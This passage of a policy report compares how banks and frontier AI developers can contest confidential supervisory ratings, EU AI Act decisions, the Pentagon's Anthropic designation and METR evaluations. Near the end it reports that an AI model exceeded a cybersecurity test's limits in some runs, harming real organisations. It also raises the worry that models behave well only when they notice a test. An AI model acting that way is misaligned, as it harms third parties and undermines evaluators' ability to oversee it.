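While the first case was going back to the district court, the bank was already pursuing a second suit over its next examination, according to American Banker's *Bank wins right to sue regulator over Camels rating*. In the second suit, the FDIC raised the defenses it had missed in the first. The Northern District of Illinois' *Builders Bank v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2018) records the FDIC's arguments that the rating wasn't final, because Congress had created an internal appeal, and that the bank was really disputing its capital requirement.

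By then Builders Bank had merged into a company that wasn't a bank. The company had no use for a better rating, so that part of the case was moot. It still wanted compensation for the extra insurance premiums it had paid. The district court rejected that claim too, reasoning that the bank no longer existed and its successor hadn't sued.

The case returned to the Seventh Circuit. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC*, Easterbrook (2019) held that the successor had inherited any claim to a refund but had sued under the wrong law. The APA applies only when a party has no other adequate remedy in court, and a separate statute lets the FDIC refund or credit excess premiums. The successor didn't mention that statute until after it had lost in the district court, and Easterbrook refused to help it a second time.

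Nearly four years after the examination, no court had decided whether the bank deserved a 3 or a 4. But the 2019 opinion described the 2017 ruling as concluding that some components of a CAMELS rating "are open to judicial review". That is firmer than what the court held in 2017, and a bank that sues today would quote the 2019 wording.

The case also shows that a lawsuit can make a bank's confidential rating public, since anyone can now read that the FDIC rated Builders Bank a 4. A bank can ask a judge to seal the details, but one that depends on large uninsured deposits would take a serious risk by filing at all.

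Even a bank that wins in court might gain little. A court that finds a rating arbitrary will usually send it back to the agency instead of choosing a new one, and the examiners might then give the same rating with a better explanation. By then, they would probably have examined the bank again. A lawsuit therefore makes most sense for a bank that wants to settle a recurring legal question or has a large loss it can recover.

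### What the Supreme Court changed in 2024

In June 2024 the Supreme Court decided two cases that weakened federal agencies in court, but neither helps much with a disputed rating.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If examiners lowered Larkmoor's rating because they thought it had violated the Truth in Lending Act, a court that reached the question would interpret the Act without deferring to them. But the ruling left in place courts' deference to agencies on facts and policy. A court could therefore still defer to the examiners on whether late audits and a short funding plan deserve a 2 or a 3, since that doesn't depend on what a statute means.

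*Loper Bright* also wouldn't have directly affected a dispute like FDIC case 2023-01, about whether a bank's chairman was an executive officer, because the definition of "executive officer" came from a regulation. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can still defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation, but only if the text is genuinely ambiguous and the reading reflects the agency's considered, expert view.

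In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that a person the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud has a right to a jury trial if the agency seeks a civil penalty. Banks and their officers can use the same reasoning to contest fines from bank regulators, though the Court didn't decide whether it applies to those fines. A rating isn't a fine, even if it raises a bank's deposit insurance premiums, so *Jarkesy* doesn't give a bank the right to a jury trial over a management rating of 3.

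### What due process requires

A bank could also argue that the appeal process is so poor that it violates the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's property or liberty without due process of law. The bank would first have to show that it has lost something the Constitution protects. Money paid in higher premiums probably qualifies. A good rating might not, because a benefit is protected only if the bank is legally entitled to it. Harm to reputation usually isn't enough by itself, and a confidential rating harms a bank's reputation less than a public one would.

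If the bank gets past this step, the court applies the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical reports. He could respond in writing beforehand, but could get a full hearing only after the payments stopped. To decide whether that was fair, the Supreme Court weighed three things:

1. the private interest at stake;
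2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The Court ruled against Eldridge, even though people in his position typically waited more than a year for a decision. It thought written medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and that he could recover the missed payments if he won later.

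Under the test, Larkmoor's private interest in its management rating is substantial but mostly financial. The FDIC can refund excess premiums, but Larkmoor can't recover the $1 million it spent on new software during the appeal or revive an acquisition that fell through. Larkmoor therefore has a stronger case for a faster decision or a stay than for a more elaborate hearing.

The risk of error depends on the type of dispute. A disagreement about the value of a loan is a bit like Eldridge's case, because a reviewer can learn most of what matters from the file. A management rating depends more on interviews and impressions, so hearing from the people involved could be more useful. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), an earlier case about welfare benefits, the Court required a hearing before payments stopped, partly because decisions to stop them often depended on whether officials believed someone.

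The government wants to act quickly when a bank is in danger, and the Supreme Court has given bank regulators broad freedom to do so. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed the FDIC to suspend an indicted bank president before holding a hearing, even though a decision could take 90 days after he requested a hearing. Cost is a weaker argument, at least for now, because banks file so few appeals.

Suppose an oral hearing costs the two sides $50,000 and a wrong finding costs the bank $1 million. The hearing is worth holding if it corrects a mistake in more than 5 percent of the appeals where the bank uses it, after subtracting any correct findings it causes the panel to reverse. Courts don't usually do this calculation, and nobody knows the real percentage, but the example shows roughly how the second and third factors trade off.

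A court would probably require the agency to give Larkmoor the reasons for its rating and a fair chance to respond, which the agencies already do. It probably wouldn't require a reviewer from outside the agency. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the same body can investigate a case and decide it, unless there is evidence of actual bias or an unacceptable risk of it. A bank would have a better argument if a reviewer had relied on evidence the bank had no chance to answer.

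### The 2012 hearing and the 2024 bill

Because the courts and the Constitution offer little recourse, banks have asked Congress for an outside reviewer. In 2012 a House subcommittee held a hearing on H.R. 3461, the Financial Institutions Examination Fairness and Reform Act. The bill would have created an ombudsman at the FFIEC, the council of bank regulators, to oversee appeals from banks and credit unions supervised by any of those regulators.

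Hill quotes two industry witnesses. Noah Wilcox, who ran a small Minnesota bank, described a trend toward "arbitrary, micromanaged, and unreasonably harsh examinations". Ken Watts, of the West Virginia Credit Union League, said examiners focused too much on their own idea of best practice and not enough on the law. Examiners had good reason to be stricter just after the 2008 crisis, so these complaints don't prove that their findings were wrong. But a bank that thinks the whole agency has become too strict won't expect much relief from a reviewer who works there.

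The bill didn't become law, and neither did a later version that the House passed in 2018. In May 2024 Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky introduced H.R. 8264, the *Bank Supervision Appeals Improvement Act of 2024*. It would instead have kept appeals inside each agency but given the bank a right to go to court afterward.

Larkmoor would first have appealed to the agency's head of supervision, within 30 days. If it lost, a panel of three would have reviewed the finding de novo. One member would have had experience at a regulator. Another would have been a lawyer or accountant who hadn't worked for a banking agency in ten years. The third would have been a former senior executive whom a bank, credit union or trade association had recommended.

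The panel could only have made a recommendation, which the head of the agency would have had to personally ratify or reject within 45 days. At an agency with a board, every board member would have had to take part in that decision. The agency could have dismissed panel members at any time, so they would have had less protection than their three-year terms suggest.

The right to sue was the most valuable part of the bill. Larkmoor would have had 60 days to challenge the agency head's decision in a federal appeals court, and nobody could have argued that the decision wasn't ready for review. The bill didn't set a standard of review, so judges would presumably have applied the ordinary, deferential one. It expired with that Congress in January 2025.

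### A board outside the agencies

The FAIR Exams Act, H.R. 940, returned to the idea of an outside reviewer. It would create an Office of Independent Examination Review at the FFIEC, and a House committee approved it in May 2025, according to Congress Docket's *FAIR Exams Act*. A similar plan then became part of a much larger package of banking measures, the Main Street Capital Access Act, H.R. 6955. The House passed the package by 270 votes to 155 on 21 July 2026, as reported in Ripon Advance's *House advances Barr and Hill’s Main Street Capital Access Act to Senate* (2026). (The Hill in that title is Representative French Hill.)

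The House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 6955, the Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026), the version prepared for the House floor, would create a three-member review board. The President would nominate the members, and the Senate would confirm them. They would serve three-year terms, and no more than two could belong to the same party. Nobody who had worked for a bank or a bank regulator in the previous two years could join.

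Larkmoor could appeal any material supervisory determination in its final examination report directly to this board. It would have the right to a hearing, to question agency employees under oath and to obtain documents, all rights it lacks now. The board would decide de novo, and its decision would bind both the bank and the agency. If the record closed on the day of the hearing, Larkmoor would get a decision within 120 days of filing, compared with 210 at the FDIC today.

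The bill would also fix specific problems with the existing appeals. Larkmoor could dispute the facts behind a proposed enforcement order even if the order was based on unsafe practices. An agency couldn't use a pending appeal as a reason to delay an application, so the FDIC couldn't hold up Larkmoor's purchase of a smaller bank on that ground. A bank with a composite rating of 2 would no longer lose its "well managed" status because of a 3 for management, which would remove one of the main reasons to appeal.

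However, the draft has several weaknesses:

- **Vacancies.** After the first six months, the board could act only with all three members. One resignation could stop every appeal in the country until the Senate confirmed a replacement, and one recusal could block a case.
- **Time to prepare.** The bank would have 30 days to file, though another clause calls this a 60-day period. It could request the agency's evidence in the first seven days, and the agency would have 14 days to supply it. That could leave only nine days to read the evidence and write the appeal.
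- **Early downgrades.** The right covers only findings in a final examination report. A bank that the agency downgraded before the examination was over, like the one in FDIC case 2023-03, might have to wait for the report.
- **Stays.** The appeal provisions don't give the board power to suspend a finding.

The bill would also repeal the part of section 309 that requires internal appeals. An agency could presumably keep its own process, but the agency and the board couldn't review the same finding at the same time. A bank that appealed to the agency first would probably miss the board's deadline unless the board extended it. Banks would therefore lose a fairly cheap way to correct obvious mistakes.

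The draft doesn't mention going to court after the board's decision. A bank that lost could argue that a binding decision by the last available reviewer is final, and its case would be much stronger than Builders Bank's.

### Would an outside board weaken supervision?

Better Markets objected to former bankers overturning examiners' findings at the FDIC, and the same concern applies to this board. One seat must go to someone with at least ten years as a senior manager in private finance. Another can go to anyone with private-sector experience in financial services who has been out of the banking agencies for five years. A President could therefore fill two of the three seats from the industry, and two votes would presumably decide a case.

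The FDIC's 2022 argument about accountability would be stronger here, because its insurance fund could have to pay for a decision in which the FDIC had no say. Examiners might also avoid writing up a weakness they saw in interviews if the finding would be hard to defend under oath.

However, the board could also make supervision stricter, because it would have to check the quality of a sample of each agency's examinations, whether or not anyone had appealed. These checks could reveal ratings that are too lenient, as well as other mistakes that appeals miss. If Congress could pass only one part of the plan, this requirement might be the best one.

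A single board should also treat banks more consistently than four separate systems do. But the bill requires it to apply the policies of whichever agency made the finding, so if the OCC and the FDIC had different policies on emergency funding plans, two banks with identical plans could still get different results.

### Hill's case for repairing the internal appeals

Hill proposed a more modest set of changes in 2015:

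1. Banks should be able to go directly to a dedicated appeals body outside the examination staff.
2. That body should hear a broad range of disputes de novo, including the findings behind an enforcement order that the bank has accepted.
3. It should publish detailed decisions.

Hill acknowledged that these changes don't go as far as creating a single "super-Ombudsman" for all the agencies, but argued that they "target observable weaknesses in the current processes". Past appeals offer some support for this approach. National banks did far better before the OCC's Ombudsman than credit unions did before the NCUA's committee, although both were internal, so the details of each system probably matter a great deal.

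Since then, the agencies have moved toward de novo review. But a bank appealing at the FDIC usually still has to go to the Division Director first, and it may never be able to appeal the facts behind a consent order it signs.

An agency that improves its own appeals process can also undo the improvements, as the FDIC did in 2022. It may not look very hard for problems either. In 2012 the inspectors general of all four agencies reviewed their agencies' appeals, but Hill found that none compared results across agencies or suggested extensive changes. Congress could make Hill's three changes much harder to repeal by writing them into section 309. This would not require a new board, and each agency would remain responsible for its own ratings.

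### Prospects in the new Congress

The House bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, according to *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate* (Williams, 2026). If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and someone will have to introduce it again.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*). Before the election, Williams (2026) predicted in *What banks can expect if Democrats sweep Congress* that this would lead to closer oversight of bank regulation. New committee leaders with that priority seem unlikely to start by making it easier for banks to overturn examiners' findings.

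Congress may still create an appeals board, though. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024, so about 50 Democrats must have voted for the package. The package also contained many other measures, from rules for new banks to merger deadlines, so their votes are weak evidence of whether they wanted an appeals board. A narrower bill with Hill's changes and a regular check on the quality of examinations might have a better chance of passing.

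### The European Central Bank's review board

The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014. Every year it scores each bank from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), then issues a formal decision that can require the bank to hold more capital. Because this decision is legally binding and addressed to the bank, a European bank rarely has to argue about whether there is a decision it can appeal.

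A bank that objects can go to the Administrative Board of Review, which the ECB set up under the 2013 regulation that gave it its supervisory powers. The board has five members and two alternates, with experience in banking or finance. The ECB appoints them for a five-year term, which it can extend once. They can't be current staff of the ECB or of the national supervisors it works with.

| | 2024 House bill | 2026 House bill | European board |
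|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The head of the agency | The President, with the Senate's consent | The ECB |
| Bank's deadline to file | 30 days | 30 days | One month |
| How they review | De novo | De novo | For legal and procedural errors, respecting the ECB's discretion |
| Effect of their view | Recommendation | Binding decision | Advisory opinion |
| Court afterward | Federal appeals court | Not specified | General Court of the EU |

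The review board has two months to give its opinion. The ECB's Supervisory Board must take the opinion into account and draft a new decision, which can withdraw the original, change it or repeat it. The ECB's Governing Council then has up to ten working days to object. The bank receives the review board's opinion along with the new decision, so it will know if the ECB rejected the advice. Filing for review doesn't suspend the original decision, but the review board can propose that the Governing Council suspend it.

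After that review, or instead of it, the bank can sue in the General Court of the European Union, normally within two months. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

Few banks use the ECB's review board, just as few American banks use the appeals available to them. The board has generally handled no more than a handful of cases a year, and most of its opinions have recommended keeping the substance of the ECB's decision, sometimes with better reasons. The ECB doesn't routinely publish the opinions, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the banks had weak cases or the board was too cautious.

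Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German development bank, brought one of the board's earliest cases because it wanted its national supervisor to oversee it instead of the ECB. After about six weeks, the board concluded in November 2014 that the ECB's decision was lawful. The bank sued and lost in the General Court in 2017 and in the Court of Justice in May 2019. The General Court used the board's opinion to help establish the ECB's reasons, so a bank that asks for a review may strengthen the case against it.

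Other banks have done better in court. In September 2020 the General Court partly annulled ECB decisions about the capital of several French banks, because the ECB had applied a general approach without examining each bank's circumstances. But in May 2023 the Court of Justice overturned a General Court ruling for Crédit Lyonnais, because the lower court had substituted its own assessment of the bank's risks for the ECB's. European judges will check whether the supervisor made its assessment properly, but they are almost as reluctant as American judges to replace it with their own.

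The ECB can ignore the European board's advice, but this weakness is limited because the ECB has to give reasons and a court may review them. An American agency could create a similar advisory board without a new law from Congress. But if the banks it supervises still couldn't challenge its decisions in court, the agency could reject the board's advice with little consequence.

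## Which official judgments AI developers can contest today

As of December 2026, no public authority appears to give AI developers a confidential rating that changes their legal position, as a CAMELS rating does for a bank. Official judgments that do have legal consequences for developers are mostly public. Other authorities test models and keep some of their findings private, but the findings have no direct legal effect.

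| Judgment | Confidential? | Direct legal effect | How a developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU classification of a model as posing systemic risk | No | Extra safety duties | Arguments to the European Commission, then the EU courts |
| EU fine or restriction on a model | Only during the investigation | Payment, or loss of the EU market | Written reply to the Commission, then the EU courts |
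| US Defense Department designation as a supply-chain risk | No | Loss of military business | Federal court |
| Penalty under California or New York law | No | Payment | Defending the case in court |
| Model tests by US or UK government institutes | Partly | None | Informal discussion |
| Outside evaluation that a developer has agreed to | Partly | None | Redactions, comments on drafts and public replies |

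### How the EU classifies a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". Their providers must test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* sets out two ways to classify a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. A model qualifies automatically if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

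The presumption is fairly easy to check. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of data, that gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an official page on the procedure, the provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission from when the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. In its notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for example because it performs far worse than others trained with as much computing power. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model stays in the category. The article sets no deadline for the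 Commission's answer and doesn't suspend the classification while the provider waits.

If the Commission designates a provider's model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Each request must give new reasons that have arisen since the designation.

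The EU's reassessment takes account of later changes, but a provider can't use it to argue that the Commission misjudged the original facts. This is almost the reverse of the FDIC's rule, under which a panel can correct an old mistake but must ignore later improvements. As worded, the EU's reassessment also doesn't cover a provider that crossed the computing threshold and failed to persuade the Commission the first time.

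The provider would have to take those complaints to the General Court of the EU, normally within two months. The AI Act has no equivalent of section 309, so until a case reaches the court, the Commission reviews its own decisions. The court can annul a designation, but if it treats AI models as it has treated banks' capital requirements, it will check the Commission's facts and procedure without replacing the Commission's technical judgment.

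The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category. A developer can therefore criticize its classification publicly, which a bank can't do with its rating. The classification has only two outcomes, so it gives customers much less information than a grade from 1 to 5 would.

### Procedural rights in an EU enforcement case

Providers have more detailed rights when the Commission wants to fine them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so the percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million.

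Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can ask for more time. The regulation doesn't provide for an oral hearing, whereas an FDIC panel must hold one if the bank asks.

The rules on evidence are more generous in one respect than those for American banks. Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can see every document they mention, with confidential parts removed. It can also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the rest of the Commission's file, normally without redactions, but they can't tell the provider what is in it. If the Commission compared a developer's safeguards with a competitor's, these experts could check the comparison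 without revealing the competitor's secrets. Larkmoor, the invented bank, has no similar way to check examiners' comparisons of its controls with those at other banks.

But even the outside experts can't see the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. And the right to see the file applies only in cases that may lead to a fine, so a provider disputing a classification can't rely on it.

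The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and the same access that the provider's own employees have. Where the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, the Commission can also make the provider turn off logs of what the testers do. This makes it harder for the provider to adjust the model's behavior for the test, but a provider that later disputed the results would have no record of its own and would have to rely on the testers' records.

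A provider can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise. The Commission has to consider whether the expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months, which could count against many of the people who know these models best. An objection gives the Commission grounds to remove an expert only if it proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't qualify, and few objections are likely to meet that standard. Even if one does, the Commission may keep the expert.

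The Commission's power to keep a model off the market in urgent cases has the fewest safeguards and could do the most damage. The Commission can use it before opening proceedings, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. Article 94 of the AI Act borrows a rule from EU product-safety law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before a restriction. In urgent cases, the rule lets authorities act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterward, and this exception would presumably cover these interim measures. The provider could ask the court to suspend the measure, but suing doesn't suspend it automatically.

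Courts have the most power over fines. Under Article 101, the EU's judges have "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can therefore set the amount themselves instead of sending the case back to the Commission, but a developer that sues risks a larger fine.

### The first four months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright. A request isn't a judgment on the company, but each one restarts the Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

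On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the Commission whether the Act gave it any means to respond. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers.

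No fine, recall or contested designation appears to have become public by early December, so nobody knows how these rights work in a real dispute. More rules of this kind may follow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes another draft with similar time limits, under which operators of online platforms and models would see the file only through outside advisers.

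### American state laws and federal testing

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. The office holds confidential information about developers' risks, much as a bank supervisor does, but the law doesn't require it to grade the developers.

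If the state's Attorney General thinks a developer has broken the law, the state can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer doesn't need a special appeal because it pays nothing unless the state wins in court.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too relies on lawsuits by the Attorney General, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which examines New York's state-chartered banks. The office will oversee large developers and report on them each year. The law doesn't tell it to rate them, but its staff would have colleagues who know how to run a confidential rating system.

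The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the main federal tester and has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can't fine a developer or withhold a license for a bad result. A developer that disagrees can argue with the testers or, in the end, stop cooperating. A developer that stopped could lose government sales if other agencies relied on the tests when buying software, but those agencies would make that decision separately.

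On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Unless the bill provided otherwise, a developer could challenge the board's final orders under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the board also issued ratings, developers could face the same dispute that has made it hard for banks to sue, over whether a rating is a final agency action.

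### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The American judgment with the most serious consequences so far, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, had little to do with safety testing. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department. The two later disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that it wouldn't be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

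In early March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

One of these laws, a procurement statute, normally entitles a supplier to notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it. But if the agency's head decides that national security urgently requires the exclusion, the agency can exclude the supplier first and provide the notice later. Under the same law, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had a clear right to sue over this designation, which Builders Bank lacked when it sued over its rating.

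The courts split on whether to protect Anthropic while its cases were pending. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in the case about the other law. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing but agreed to hear the case quickly. Its decision in that case still came more than six months after the designation, about as long as an FDIC appeal can take.

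They also split on the merits. In August, Lin ruled that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized them.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't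 cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin's ruling remained in effect, so Anthropic had won one case but was still under the other designation. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, criticized the appeals court's decision for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

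The dispute is an imperfect guide to how courts would treat a safety rating, because judges give the military unusual latitude over its suppliers. But it shows that a developer can get a court to examine an agency's reasons within months if a statute provides for it. It also suggests that the right to sue helps a developer much less if the designation stays in force until the court rules.

### What a developer can change in an outside evaluation

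In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and that METR would publish its results.

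The clearest difference between METR, Anthropic's evaluator, and a bank supervisor is authority. A bank can't send its examiners home or edit their report, whereas Anthropic controls METR's access and has controlled some of what METR could publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

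Anthropic's control over reviews changed between two rounds. METR published the first review on 20 October, covering a section of Anthropic's August risk report on whether its models might act against their developers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. METR had agreed to these terms before the new access began. Anthropic didn't redact or veto anything. After comments from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, but it didn't change its conclusions.

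The November reviews were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic could redact only information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other AI developers move faster.

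*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews between 12 August and 29 October, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the missing parts included an analysis of what might slow further progress.

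METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less sure and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, which readers of the public report alone couldn't have known. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

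In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also responded in public, which would be illegal for a bank responding to its examiners. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

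METR has handled corrections more openly than most appeal systems do. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Among other things, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. When Anthropic planned changes, METR updated its review but also published the original and recommended reading that version. Readers could therefore see the criticism that had led to the changes, which outsiders can't do when bank examiners drop a draft finding.

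Evaluators can also check whether a company's redactions are reasonable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), evaluators read the complete risk report and assessed what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, though Anthropic could still ignore their opinion.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, had different terms again. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide what METR disclosed from their private evidence but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The heavy redactions in November may therefore reflect the subject more than how these evaluations usually work.

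### Replies to government testers and auditors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. It isn't a regulator and doesn't certify models as safe. It doesn't appear to have a formal appeal process, and a developer would have little to appeal because a bad result carries no penalty. Publishing a bad result can still hurt a company's reputation, so a chance to reply matters.

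AISI reported on 4 August that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published the assessment on 23 October alongside an independent report on AISI's website.

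The two accounts agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test may not behave well elsewhere. Readers could compare both explanations, but nobody was responsible for deciding between them.

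Private audits may become more common. According to Anthropic, several companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't by itself create a right to appeal an auditor's findings. While audits remain voluntary, developers can negotiate over drafts and redactions in each contract. They would lose much of that bargaining power if a regulator relied on auditors' findings, because they could no longer refuse or end an audit without consequences.

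## What review rights AI developers should have over confidential ratings

Suppose a government agency grades how well each frontier developer manages the dangers of its models, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and keeps the grades confidential. A developer with a 3 or worse can't release a new model until it fixes what the agency criticized. Since 2023 people have proposed most parts of such a system, but they have written much more about what a supervisor could do than about how a developer could contest the supervisor's decisions.

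### What the published proposals offer

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggests a supervisory authority that could publicly name developers who break safety rules and revoke their licenses, where licenses are required, as financial regulators can. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) suggests it might even make sense for some regulators to work permanently in developers' offices.

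Peter Wills's post *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* bases its argument on bank supervision. Under his proposal, a developer couldn't train a model above a certain size without accepting supervisors, who could read its internal documents, interview its staff, delay its releases and, in extreme cases, revoke its license. Wills warns that supervisors might use this discretion arbitrarily. He relies on careful design and good hiring to prevent that, and the post doesn't describe a way for developers to appeal. In the paper the post is based on, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work.

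The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, included an appeal process in a model bill it drafted in 2024. As Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *RTFB*, a blog post about the bill, developers of the most capable models would need permits to train and release them. Three judges, drawn at random from a pool appointed by the permitting agency, would decide each application within 60 days. A developer that lost could go to a permanent appeal board, which could consider the case de novo, and then to court. The Center for AI Policy (2025) later published a different bill, in which independent auditors would assess a developer before it got a permit to release a model. Its announcement of that bill doesn't mention appeals.

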